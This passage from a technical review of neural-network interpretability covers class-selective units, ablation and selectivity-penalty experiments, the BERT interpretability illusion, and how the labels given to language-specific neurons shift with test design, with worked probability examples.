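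AlexNet contains real units much like the second one. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of only 0.11 among its top 100 images. Most images don't activate such a unit at all, so its average activation outside any given class is low and its index is high for many classes. In the last hidden layer, the mean index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. One unit had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans. A high index in these layers often reflects sparse activity more than a preference for one class.

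Human judgment didn't settle the disagreement. Gale and colleagues generated synthetic images that strongly activate a unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. At least 80 percent of the volunteers said yes for fewer than 5 percent of the units in the two hidden layers tested. One of these looked like a dog unit, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but its average response was highest for computer monitors.

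Another method, Network Dissection, labels a unit by how well the active area of its response map overlaps with an object's position in the picture. Gale and colleagues examined the unit with the highest overlap score for buses in GoogLeNet, another image classifier. On average, the unit responded about three times as strongly to buses as to other images. But none of its 100 most activating images showed a bus, in a test set of 100,000 pictures, 300 of them of buses.

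Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but they call the required level of selectivity a matter of terminology. They suggest one reasonable standard: at some threshold, the unit should respond to more than half of the images in the category, and most of the images it responds to should belong to that category. The butterfly unit fails this standard, but it does respond to something more common in monarchs than in other classes, perhaps a pattern or color, so "a feature common in monarchs" would be a better label than "monarch detector".

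### Deleting selective units

A unit's selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses that unit. Morcos and colleagues tested this by ablation, setting one unit's activation to zero and measuring how much the network's error rose on new images. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet.

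Selective units were no more important than others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's index and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less harm. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Using mutual information instead of the index gave similar results, so the information the index misses doesn't explain them.

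However, overall accuracy is a poor test of a unit that is useful for only one class. If removing a unit made one of 1,000 equally common classes unrecognizable, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues (2018) measured each class separately and found that removing selective units did impair specific classes, though not always the one the unit preferred. Gains in other classes often hid these losses in the overall accuracy.

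Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out two deeper limits of ablation. If several units do the same job, removing any one of them does little harm, even if the job is essential. Ablation also tests a trained network whose other units developed alongside the missing one, so it can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place.

### Training with more or less selectivity

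To answer that question, Leavitt and Morcos made selectivity part of what the network learns. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which for a classifier measures how far its predictions are from the correct classes. They added a second term:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

The mean is calculated in three steps:

1. For each unit, average the activation over all positions in each image, then over all images of each class, and compute the selectivity index from these class means.
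2. Average the index over the units in each layer.
3. Average the results over the layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate.

The final layer is left out because it has to be selective. The researcher sets α before training. If α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss and training reduces it, while a positive α makes training increase it. This works because the index, unlike a count of top images, changes smoothly with the weights, so the training algorithm can calculate which adjustments will raise or lower it.

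In their main experiment, Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They trained 20 copies for each setting, each starting from different random weights.

| α | Mean selectivity | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | Not significantly different from ordinary training |
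| Below −3.5 | Below 0.10 | Increasingly worse |
| 5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

Reducing selectivity by more than a third improved accuracy by two percentage points, and selectivity could fall by about two-thirds before accuracy dropped below its original level. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy, even at the smallest positive value of α. In other networks, reducing selectivity did little harm but didn't improve accuracy. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around two percentage points.

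These results go beyond correlation and ablation because Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity itself and let the rest of the network adapt. Batch normalization also lowers selectivity, but it changes many other things, so a correlation between low selectivity and good performance could have another cause. With the added term, the researchers showed that these networks don't need to learn as much selectivity as they normally do. They could also test whether more selectivity would help, which ablation can't do.

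The penalty might have only moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest possible index. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved, except in the last two convolutional layers. In those layers, which are close to the output, the maximum stayed about the same, so class-selective combinations remained available even though single units had become less selective.

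They also compared whole layers using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations, rescalings and constant shifts. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the penalty did more than rearrange the same information. Ignoring shifts matters because a unit can lower its index just by adding a constant to all its responses. The comparison rules out such shifts as the whole explanation, but they could still account for some of the drop in the index.

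The index can miss information about class, which also limits the conclusion. The penalty discourages units that strongly prefer one class, but a unit like the one whose responses range from 1 to 10 can have a modest index and still identify every class. The experiment therefore shows that the networks can do without strong preferences for single classes, but not that they can do without units that carry information about class.

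Whether selectivity helps also depends on the test. In a follow-up, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested similar networks on altered images. Less selective networks did better on images with ordinary damage such as noise or blur, by as much as 4 percent on Tiny ImageNet, but worse against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the pixels calculated to cause a mistake. Reducing selectivity also spread the early layers' activity over more dimensions. The selectivity penalty therefore changes other properties of the network, and one of these may directly cause the differences in performance.

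### The first pass through the data

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks develop so much selectivity if they do as well or better with less. They tracked ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, through 90 epochs (passes through all the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

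They then applied the selectivity penalty to the early and middle layers at different times, with α at −20, far beyond the range that Leavitt and Morcos had found safe. Networks penalized from the start were clearly less accurate. When the penalty began after the first epoch, or at any later point up to the fifth, networks did almost as well as those without the penalty. A weaker penalty, with α at −1, made little difference even from the start.

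Ablating the most selective units in the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, most clearly in the deepest of these layers. Yet throughout training it did less damage than ablating random units. In the last group of layers, ablating selective units did more damage than ablating random ones throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units provide a crude shortcut at the start of training. Early and late layers respond to images in similar ways at that stage, so the late layers may be able to pass on class preferences that form in the early ones. As the network learns better solutions, the early preferences remain but are no longer useful.

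The timing result is convincing, but the role of selectivity is less certain. A strong penalty at the start could disrupt learning for reasons that have little to do with selectivity. Ranadive and colleagues describe both reducing and increasing selectivity in the first epochs as harmful. When the penalty was switched off after the first few epochs, networks recovered slowly, over more than 20 epochs. Early selectivity therefore seems to help this network learn, but its absence doesn't cause permanent damage.

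### Selectivity and model size

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied how selectivity changes as models grow. They focused on "Rosetta Neurons", which have close counterparts in independently trained models. To find them, they ran two models on the same inputs (about 10 million tokens for language models) and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. A pair qualifies if each neuron is the other's best match.

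They applied this method to language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and vision models with 80 million to 5 billion. The number of shared neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the total therefore multiplies the number of shared neurons by only about 1.4 to 1.6, so they make up a smaller fraction of larger models.

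The shared neurons also became more selective as model size increased. In the Pythia language models and the OpenCLIP vision models, the excess kurtosis of their responses across inputs rose, while that of the other neurons stayed near zero or fell slightly. A different measure for language models, which uses a neuron's output weights to calculate how unevenly it promotes vocabulary tokens, showed the same pattern. This agreement is useful evidence because the first measure is based on what activates a neuron and the second on its effect on the output.

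For the vision models, Dravid's group also asked the AI model GPT-5.4 to judge whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron had a single visual feature in common. The fraction of neurons that passed rose with model size among the shared neurons and fell among the rest. When given smaller sets of new images, GPT-5.4 was 79 percent accurate at predicting which ones would activate a neuron, compared with 50 percent by chance. But as with AlexNet, the top images don't show what a neuron's weaker responses represent.

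None of this means that larger models are more selective on average, because the less selective neurons make up a growing share of them. Dravid and colleagues explain the split as competition for limited capacity. Suppose that features are ranked by importance, and that the importance of the feature with rank r is proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1. Let sᵣ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. The model divides a budget proportional to its number of neurons, N, so as to maximize

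Σ r^−β × log(1 + sᵣ)

Because of the logarithm, isolating a mixed feature is worth more than making an isolated one cleaner. In the best solution, features above a certain rank get their own neurons and the rest stay mixed. The number of isolated features grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. If β is 2, quadrupling the neurons doubles the number of isolated features and makes them cleaner. This fits the data, but the model uses an assumed distribution of importance rather than a measured one.

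Dravid's group removed 2,672 shared neurons, out of 36,864 neurons in total, from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. This made the model's predictions much worse than removing equal numbers of other neurons from the same layers. The experiment tests something different from the ones on image classifiers, whose results seem to conflict with it. The researchers chose the neurons because they recur across models, so the damage shows that the model depends on shared neurons, but not that it depends on their selectivity. A fairer comparison would remove shared neurons of high and low selectivity separately.

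One shared neuron passed the kind of test that AlexNet's butterfly unit failed. Dravid's group used a neuron from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's activation and took the top ones until they had as much text as the collection's real JavaScript. The F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was 0.98. Random selection scored 0.06, and a neuron that also activated on JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09. This is strong evidence that a single neuron can be both precise and sensitive, although the test covered only whole functions in this collection and doesn't show how the neuron would do on other kinds of text.

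### Specialization in small networks

A small network lets researchers define the right answer in advance. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data in 25 clusters. The number the network had to predict depended on a different direction in the input for each cluster. To do well, a network had to identify both the cluster an input came from and the direction relevant to that cluster.

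They measured specialization in two ways. The first was the angle between a neuron's weights and the plane formed by one cluster's center and its relevant direction. They counted a neuron as specialized if the cosine of this angle was at least 0.9, which practically never happens by chance. The second was the share of a specialized neuron's total squared activation that came from its own cluster. This share would be 0.04 if the neuron responded equally to all clusters.

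The table compares four activation functions, the fixed functions that turn a neuron's weighted sums into its activation. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and GELU is a smoother version. ReGLU and SwiGLU pass one weighted sum through such a function, then multiply the result by a second weighted sum.

| Activation function | Active neurons with specialized weights | Mean share of activation from own cluster |
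|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 0.65 |
| GELU | 77.7% | 0.44 |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 0.95 |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 0.67 |

GELU ranks first by the share of active neurons with specialized weights, but last by how exclusively those neurons respond. A neuron with weights suited to one cluster can still respond to inputs from others, because those inputs can also vary along the directions it is sensitive to.

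Abedsoltan and colleagues argue that specialization is useful. As the number of clusters grew, their networks needed fewer examples than methods that learn one set of relevant directions for all the data, and they prove that such an advantage exists in a simplified setting. This is compatible with the experiments on image classifiers, because the artificial task was built so that each cluster needs its own rule, while image classes can share many features. They also compared different learning methods, which is weaker evidence that networks depend on specialized neurons than training the same network with and without them would be.

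### Information measures in a model for tables

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) also uses mutual information, here to study TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner gave the model emergency-department records and four outcomes to predict, such as admission to hospital, and looked for neurons that represent particular groups of diagnoses.

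For each diagnosis, they rank all 2,304 neurons by their mutual information with it. A neuron's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the fraction of neurons that rank at least as high, so the top neuron scores log 2,304, or 7.74. Its selectivity for a diagnosis is its surprisal for that diagnosis divided by the sum of its surprisals for all diagnoses. A neuron that ranks high for many diagnoses therefore has low selectivity, however much information it has about each one.

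The two scores can differ widely. In one task, the neuron with the most information about transport accidents had a selectivity of only 0.30. The highest selectivity in any task was 0.73, for congenital malformations, in a neuron that ranked fifth for that diagnosis. For each of the four tasks, Knauer and Rodner selected the neuron with the best combination of the two scores, and the result was statistically significant in two. They conclude that some neurons are moderately selective but that none is a grandmother cell. Their significance test relies on diagnoses being independent, but related illnesses tend to occur together.

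Because surprisal depends on rank, it can be high even if every neuron has very little information about the diagnosis. The selectivity score also depends on the number of diagnoses, as Knauer and Rodner note. Suppose a neuron has a surprisal of 6 for one diagnosis and 1 (about what random ranking would give) for each of the others. Its selectivity is 0.6 with five diagnoses and 0.2 with 25.

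## Language neurons: labels that change with the test texts

A different test set can change what a unit seems to represent, as well as how selective it seems. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports an example in BERT, a language model that converts each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each position in the list as a neuron and looked up the sentences that activated it most. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of a song. Among passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with a date and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, its top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

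Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they designed an experiment to test how common it is.

### Patterns in random directions

The experiment used 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and online novels. Annotators looked at ten sentences at a time and noted any property that several of them shared, such as a subject, a grammatical structure or a similar length. Each set contained either the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, the ten that most activated a random direction (a random weighting of all 768 neurons), or ten drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

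| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 neurons) | 80% | 8% | 6.8 of 10 |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 directions) | 82% | 18% | 6.9 of 10 |
| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 5.1 of 10 |

Across the four collections, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns, so neuron 221 was not unusual.

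The result for random directions is more serious. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, in this setting, a convincing description doesn't distinguish a neuron from a random direction. The samples were small, so the first two percentages have a margin of error of about 15 points, but the gap between them and the 14 percent for random sentences is much too large to be chance.

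### Why the descriptions change

BERT gives similar lists of numbers to similar sentences, so sentences about the same subject form clusters. The sentences farthest out in any direction are likely to come from one or two of these clusters, and so to resemble one another even if the direction has no meaning. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The outermost cluster in a given direction therefore differs from one collection to the next.

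To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. The two sets overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (average score 0.026) than when they had not (0.010; p = 0.0004). This difference shows that clustering contributes to the patterns, but because both scores are close to 0 on a scale that runs to 1, the test gives weaker support to the paper's conclusion that the patterns arise mainly from clustering.

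The paper distinguishes three ways a model could represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, mathematical sentences become more common along some direction from any starting point. If it is dataset-level, this holds only within the region that one dataset occupies. If it is local, mathematical sentences form a cluster, but they don't become steadily more common along any direction.

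Bolukbasi and colleagues used 915 common tokens to look for directions of the first two kinds. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. A random ordering would show such a trend 1.7 percent of the time. In a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-token pairs showed one. Only 1.9 percent did in all four collections, so most of these relations don't carry over from one collection to all the others.

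But 1.9 percent is still about 13,000 combinations, and the chance that a random ordering would be steady in all four collections is less than one in ten million, so some global directions do exist. The tokens most often involved are very common, such as a quotation mark, "can" and "is". A neuron's top ten sentences are unlikely to reveal this kind of relation, because each sentence has many other properties that are easier to notice.

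Some of the patterns also came from the annotators, one of whom found 0.56 patterns per direction while another found 1.6. Unusual sentences contributed too. The most atypical 1 percent of Quora questions supplied 48 percent of the top sentences in that collection, but the illusion persisted after the researchers removed these questions.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) adds that looking only at the strongest activations is one of the causes. A list of top sentences can't show how many other sentences fit the label without activating the neuron, which was the problem with AlexNet's butterfly unit.

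### Does a more varied corpus help?

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that their work may avoid the illusion. They studied "next-token neurons", whose output weights strongly promote one token. For each neuron, they kept the 20 prompts that activated it most, out of 10,000 from The Pile, a large mixture of code, books, academic writing and other material. All 50 of the sets they examined drew on at least two parts of The Pile, and 46 drew on three or more. If such different texts all fit one description, the description is more likely to hold for other texts.

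This is reasonable, but Neo and colleagues also chose neurons they expected to behave consistently, so their results don't show how much the varied corpus helped. They acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

The BERT experiment suggests that merging text collections would often hide one of a neuron's labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of a neuron's top ten activations in one collection with the range in another, and the ranges overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the other 62 percent, the top ten texts from the merged collections would all come from one of them, so researchers would see one label and miss the other. A varied corpus is therefore most useful when researchers list the top texts from each source separately and also look at texts that activate the neuron weakly.

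Researchers also have to account for the size of each source. If 60 percent of a corpus is ordinary prose, a neuron with no preference will have about 60 percent of its top activations there. Dravid and colleagues correct for this by dividing a category's share of the top activations by its share of all tokens, so a value of 1 means no preference.

### Shared words and shared scripts

Even a varied corpus can mislead if two properties of the texts occur together. A neuron that responds only to the word "bank" can appear to combine two unrelated concepts, because it responds to the word in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers. Researchers often attribute such apparent mixtures to superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has neurons.

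Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the two possibilities using 407 English nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different meanings. They paired sentences in four ways and measured how similar the neurons' activations were at the word in question:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "Bank" as a lender in both | "Bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
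| **Different word** | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

If neurons mainly represented meanings, synonyms would produce more similar activations than two senses of one word. In all nine models tested, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the opposite was true. Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as a ratio:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

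Each term is the average similarity for one type of pair. R is 0 if a shared word and a shared meaning contribute equally, and 1 if only the shared word contributes. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for two senses of one word and 0.076 for synonyms.

Several checks support this result. The order of the four conditions stayed the same when the two meanings had to be more or less different. Only 251 of the words had usable synonyms, but a version of the ratio that doesn't need synonyms changed similarly across the layers. The sentences in the main experiment came from 1960s texts, so Ait Hou and Hwa repeated it on Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns in three models, and a shared word again mattered more than a shared meaning.

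Another check, which computed the same ratio for the models' input before any processing, is less convincing. The input values were between 0.71 and 0.89. Six models exceeded their own input value in the first layer, which the paper takes as a sign that the models amplify the effect of word form. But in GPT-2 the increase was only 0.02, and by the second layer R had fallen to 0.63, below the input value. BERT and a similar model, ELECTRA, were below their input values from the first layer. There is good evidence that the effect of word form persists through the network, but much weaker evidence that the network amplifies it.

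Sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem. Of the latents active for these words, 18 to 36 percent responded about equally to both meanings, depending on the model and the layer. In GPT-2, a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same percentages. Among neurons that standard scores flag as responding to unrelated concepts, about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word, though that figure applies only to words with several meanings.

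But a latent can respond equally to both meanings of a word without representing that word. One GPT-2 latent responded equally to both meanings of 232 different words and was active on 47.5 percent of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, but a latent active that often can't identify any particular word. A latent for nouns, or for a position in the sentence, would also respond equally to both meanings of "bank". The range of 18 to 36 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of latents tied to one word.

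The evidence for single neurons is more direct. Ait Hou and Hwa first identified neurons in GPT-2 that responded consistently to one word and more strongly to it than to others, without using any information about meaning. Of these neurons, 67 percent responded about equally to both meanings of their word, and only 0.1 percent responded clearly more strongly to one.

Languages raise a similar problem, because a Hindi text differs from an English one in script as well as language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite texts in the Latin alphabet, keeping the words and their order. They identified the units associated with each language again and compared the two sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity was typically below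 0.3, and the units for the rewritten texts had near-zero overlap with those for English. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, the similarity between the original and shuffled versions often exceeded 0.7.

Many units labeled "Hindi" may therefore respond to Hindi in its usual script. Verma and colleagues describe the sets of units for the two scripts as nearly disjoint, which is somewhat too strong in general. If the two sets are the same size, a Jaccard similarity of 0.3 means that 46 percent of each set is also in the other. The comparison also depends on a cutoff, because a unit just below it for the rewritten text counts as absent. Still, the effect persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which handled the rewritten text better.

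### Labels that count languages

Researchers often label neurons by the number of languages that activate them. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, gave several models the same text in ten languages and recorded each neuron's activation at the last token, where the model begins to predict its answer. They counted a neuron as active if its activation was above zero, and gave it one of four labels:

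- all-shared, if all ten versions activated it
- partly shared, if at least two but not all of them did
- specific, if exactly one did
- non-activated, if none did

Each label applies to one example, a text and its translations. When the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B judged whether one sentence follows from another, on average 9.9 percent of its neurons were all-shared, 10.3 percent partly shared, 3.1 percent specific and 76.7 percent non-activated. The corresponding figures for LLAMA2-7B-CHAT on the same task were 22.4, 17.5, 4.8 and 55.4 percent.

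Almost no neuron kept the same label on every example. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against earlier work that assigned each neuron a permanent type. However, keeping the same label every time is a very strict requirement. One of their tasks, naming capital cities, had 348 examples, and a neuron with a 99 percent chance of getting its usual label on each one would have only a 3 percent chance of getting it on all of them. Measuring how often two examples give a neuron the same label would be more informative.

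The labels do help predict how much the model relies on a neuron. When Wang and colleagues set the all-shared neurons in BLOOMZ-7B to zero, accuracy on the sentence task fell from 53.8 to 16.7 percent in English and from 41.8 to 3.5 percent in German. Zeroing the specific neurons, or a random 15 percent of all neurons, made little difference. The German result is far below chance for a task with three possible answers, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. All-shared neurons also contributed the most to the output on average, so the experiment shows that they are important but not that this is because the languages share them.

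Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter rule in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*. They tested 20 models on 1,000 sentences in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili. In their study, a neuron is a row or column of a model's weights. It counts as active on a sentence if removing it changes the output by at least a threshold σ, whose value they don't report. It belongs to a language only if it is active on all 1,000 sentences in that language.

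Neurons that belong to all six languages are "shared". By the paper's formula, the rest of a language's neurons are "exclusive", so despite the name, an exclusive neuron may belong to as many as five languages. Each group made up roughly 0.3 percent of a model's neurons.

The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from one generation of models to the next, along with the models' scores on multilingual tests. In recent models, removing shared neurons also did much more damage per neuron than removing exclusive ones. Chen and colleagues argue that the two groups should be equally important if they play similar roles, because the same criterion selects both. But a shared neuron has to exceed the threshold on 6,000 sentences, while an exclusive one may need to exceed it on only 1,000. Neurons with large effects on every kind of text are more likely to pass the harder test, so the selection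 itself causes some of the difference in damage.

### More languages, fewer specific neurons

Category-count labels depend on how many categories the researcher includes. Suppose there are K languages, and a neuron is active in each with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it is active in one particular language and silent in the other K − 1 is q(1 − q)^(K−1). Any of the K languages could be the active one, so

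P(specific) = K × q × (1 − q)^(K−1)

The table shows what happens when q is 0.2. The neuron has no preference for any language, and only the number of languages changes.

| Languages tested | Non-activated | Specific | Partly shared | All-shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 41% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 11% | 27% | 62% | Almost 0 |
| 20 | 1% | 6% | 93% | Almost 0 |

A researcher would find many "language-specific" neurons in this population by testing five languages, but few by testing 20. Testing more languages can also make the label "specific" more likely. The label is most likely when K is about 1/q, so for a neuron with a q of 0.01, the chance keeps rising up to about 100 languages.

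Part of this dependence holds even without the assumption of independence. If a researcher adds one language to a set of at least two, a non-activated neuron can become specific, and a specific or all-shared neuron can become partly shared. A partly shared neuron stays partly shared, because at least two languages already activate it and at least one doesn't, so the percentage of partly shared neurons on the same example can't fall as languages are added.

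Wang and colleagues tested sets of three, five, seven and nine languages and found that the percentage of partly shared neurons rose with the number of languages. They conclude that more languages encourage greater sharing. If each set contained the previous one, the percentage had to rise or stay the same, regardless of how the model works.

### More texts, opposite effects

To give a neuron one label for a whole collection of texts, the researcher also has to decide how many texts must activate it. The most lenient rule counts a language if any of its texts does. By the detection formula used for concept cells, a neuron that is active on 1 percent of texts has a 10 percent chance of being active on at least one of 10 texts. The chance is 63 percent with 100 texts and 99 percent with 500. With ten languages and no preference among them, the labels change as follows:

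| Texts per language | Non-activated | Specific | Partly shared | All-shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 39% | 25% | Almost 0 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 99% | 1% |
| 500 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 6% | 94% |

The same neuron is most likely to be "specific" in a small test and "all-shared" in a large one.

Unequal sample sizes can make a neuron appear to prefer one language. If the researcher has 500 English texts and 10 in each of nine other languages, this neuron will almost certainly be active on at least one English text. It has a 40 percent chance of being inactive on all 90 of the other texts, and would then get the label "English-specific".

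The rule of Chen and colleagues has the opposite effect, because it requires a neuron to be active on every sentence. Suppose a neuron is active on 99.9 percent of sentences in each of the six languages. It has a 37 percent chance of passing all 1,000 sentences in a given language, but only a 0.2 percent chance of passing all 6,000. If it is active on 99.99 percent of sentences, the chances rise to 90 and 55 percent. A small increase in reliability, equal in all languages, would turn many exclusive neurons into shared ones. A lower threshold, or a newer model with larger effects relative to the same threshold, could produce the same change. This may account for part of the rise in shared neurons from one model generation to the next.

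A rule between these extremes is more stable. If a language counts only when at least 5 percent of its texts activate the neuron, adding texts makes the estimate of that percentage more precise without systematically shifting the label.

### What independence leaves out

Real activations are not independent. Translations have the same meaning, and related languages share words and grammar, so a neuron that is active in one language is more likely to be active in another. Texts in one language may come from the same documents or cover the same subjects, in which case 500 texts amount to fewer than 500 independent tests. Neurons also differ in how often they are active. If a neuron has a real preference, its q differs between languages, which is what the label is meant to detect.

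The departure can be large, as the results for BLOOMZ-7B show. In that model, 76.7 percent of neurons were labeled non-activated. If every neuron had the same independent chance of activation in each of the ten languages, that chance would have to be 2.6 percent to produce this share. The formula then predicts how many neurons should get each of the other labels.

| Label | Measured | Predicted by independence |
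|---|---|---|
| Non-activated | 76.7% | 76.7% (used to set q) |
| Specific | 3.1% | 20.6% |
| Partly shared | 10.3% | 2.7% |
| All-shared | 9.9% | Almost 0 |

The model has far fewer specific neurons and far more all-shared ones than it would if each neuron responded to each language independently. This may be because many neurons respond to the meaning that the translations share, or because some neurons are active on most inputs, whatever their meaning. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the model ten unrelated sentences, one in each language, instead of ten translations. Neurons active on most inputs would still be all-shared, but neurons that respond to a particular meaning would not.

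The formulas therefore show how much the labels can change when only the test changes, not how many neurons in a real model are specific.

### Cats and dogs, or mammals

Labels also depend on how finely the researcher divides the categories, as the example of unit C showed. A unit that is active on pictures of cats and dogs but not on birds, fish or trees is "partly shared" if the five groups are separate categories, but "specific" if the researcher combines cats and dogs as "mammals". Neither label is wrong, but the second is based on only two kinds of mammal, and pictures of whales and bats might not activate the unit. Researchers face the same choice when they divide harmful texts into types of harm.

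Chinese and Japanese, whose scripts share many characters, provide a real example. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) examined neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with seven languages. Of the neurons it associated with Chinese, 6.7 percent were associated with Chinese alone and the rest with a group of languages. The largest group, Chinese and Japanese, accounted for 57.6 percent. Without Japanese, and with the same cutoff, these neurons would have counted as Chinese alone, raising that share from 6.7 to about 64 percent.

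Dividing the test texts more finely can also show that a label is too narrow. Dravid and colleagues tested two neurons on JavaScript. The less successful one seems to respond to web programming in general, judging by the functions it selected. In a test with only prose and JavaScript, it might have looked like a JavaScript neuron.

The activation threshold has a similar effect. Many language models use an activation function that allows small negative values, so a threshold of zero doesn't separate "on" from "off". With that threshold, a neuron whose activations are all positive but much higher for French than for other languages counts as active in every language, while one whose activations are all negative and differ only in size for English counts as inactive in every language.

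This seems to matter in practice. The same paper compared two methods that use zero as the threshold with one that compares the full range of activations. It tested each method by replacing the activations of the neurons chosen for a language with their average in the other languages. For English, replacing the neurons chosen by the two threshold methods made no measurable difference, while replacing those chosen by the third method raised the model's prediction error on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, measured as the negative log probability of the correct token.

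### Better measures of language preference

The simplest improvement is to keep the size of each preference instead of reducing it to yes or no. A widely used score is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. As *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) explains, researchers first measure the fraction of tokens in each language that activate a neuron. They divide these fractions by their sum, so that they become shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and calculate

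LAPE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

LAPE is 0 if only one language activates the neuron, and log K if all K languages activate it equally often. Suppose a neuron is active on 30 percent of French tokens and 1 percent of tokens in each of six other languages. Using natural logarithms, its LAPE is 0.75, compared with a maximum of 1.95 for seven languages, which correctly indicates a strong preference. A method that counts every language with any activity would label this neuron all-shared.

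But LAPE doesn't show how many languages a neuron prefers. A neuron that is equally active in French and Spanish and inactive in the other five has a LAPE of 0.69. It therefore looks slightly more specific than the French neuron, although its activity doesn't distinguish French from Spanish. Researchers need to report the fraction for each language alongside the score.

LAPE also relies on a threshold for deciding when a neuron is active, which other scores avoid by using the activations themselves. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) uses 1,000 sentences in each of five languages and calculates the correlation ratio, which measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation is associated with the language. It also describes an earlier method based on average precision, which ranks sentences by activation and measures how consistently those in the target language rank above the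 rest. A random ranking has an average precision of about 0.2 with five equally common languages and 0.05 with 20, so this score also needs to be compared with its chance level.

The third method in the Llama experiment uses an overlap coefficient, which measures the area shared by the activation distributions of each pair of languages. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The method then divides the languages into two groups with as little overlap between them as possible, so a neuron can belong to one language or to a group. On Wikipedia text, replacing the activations of this method's single-language neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as replacing those of the neurons LAPE selected.

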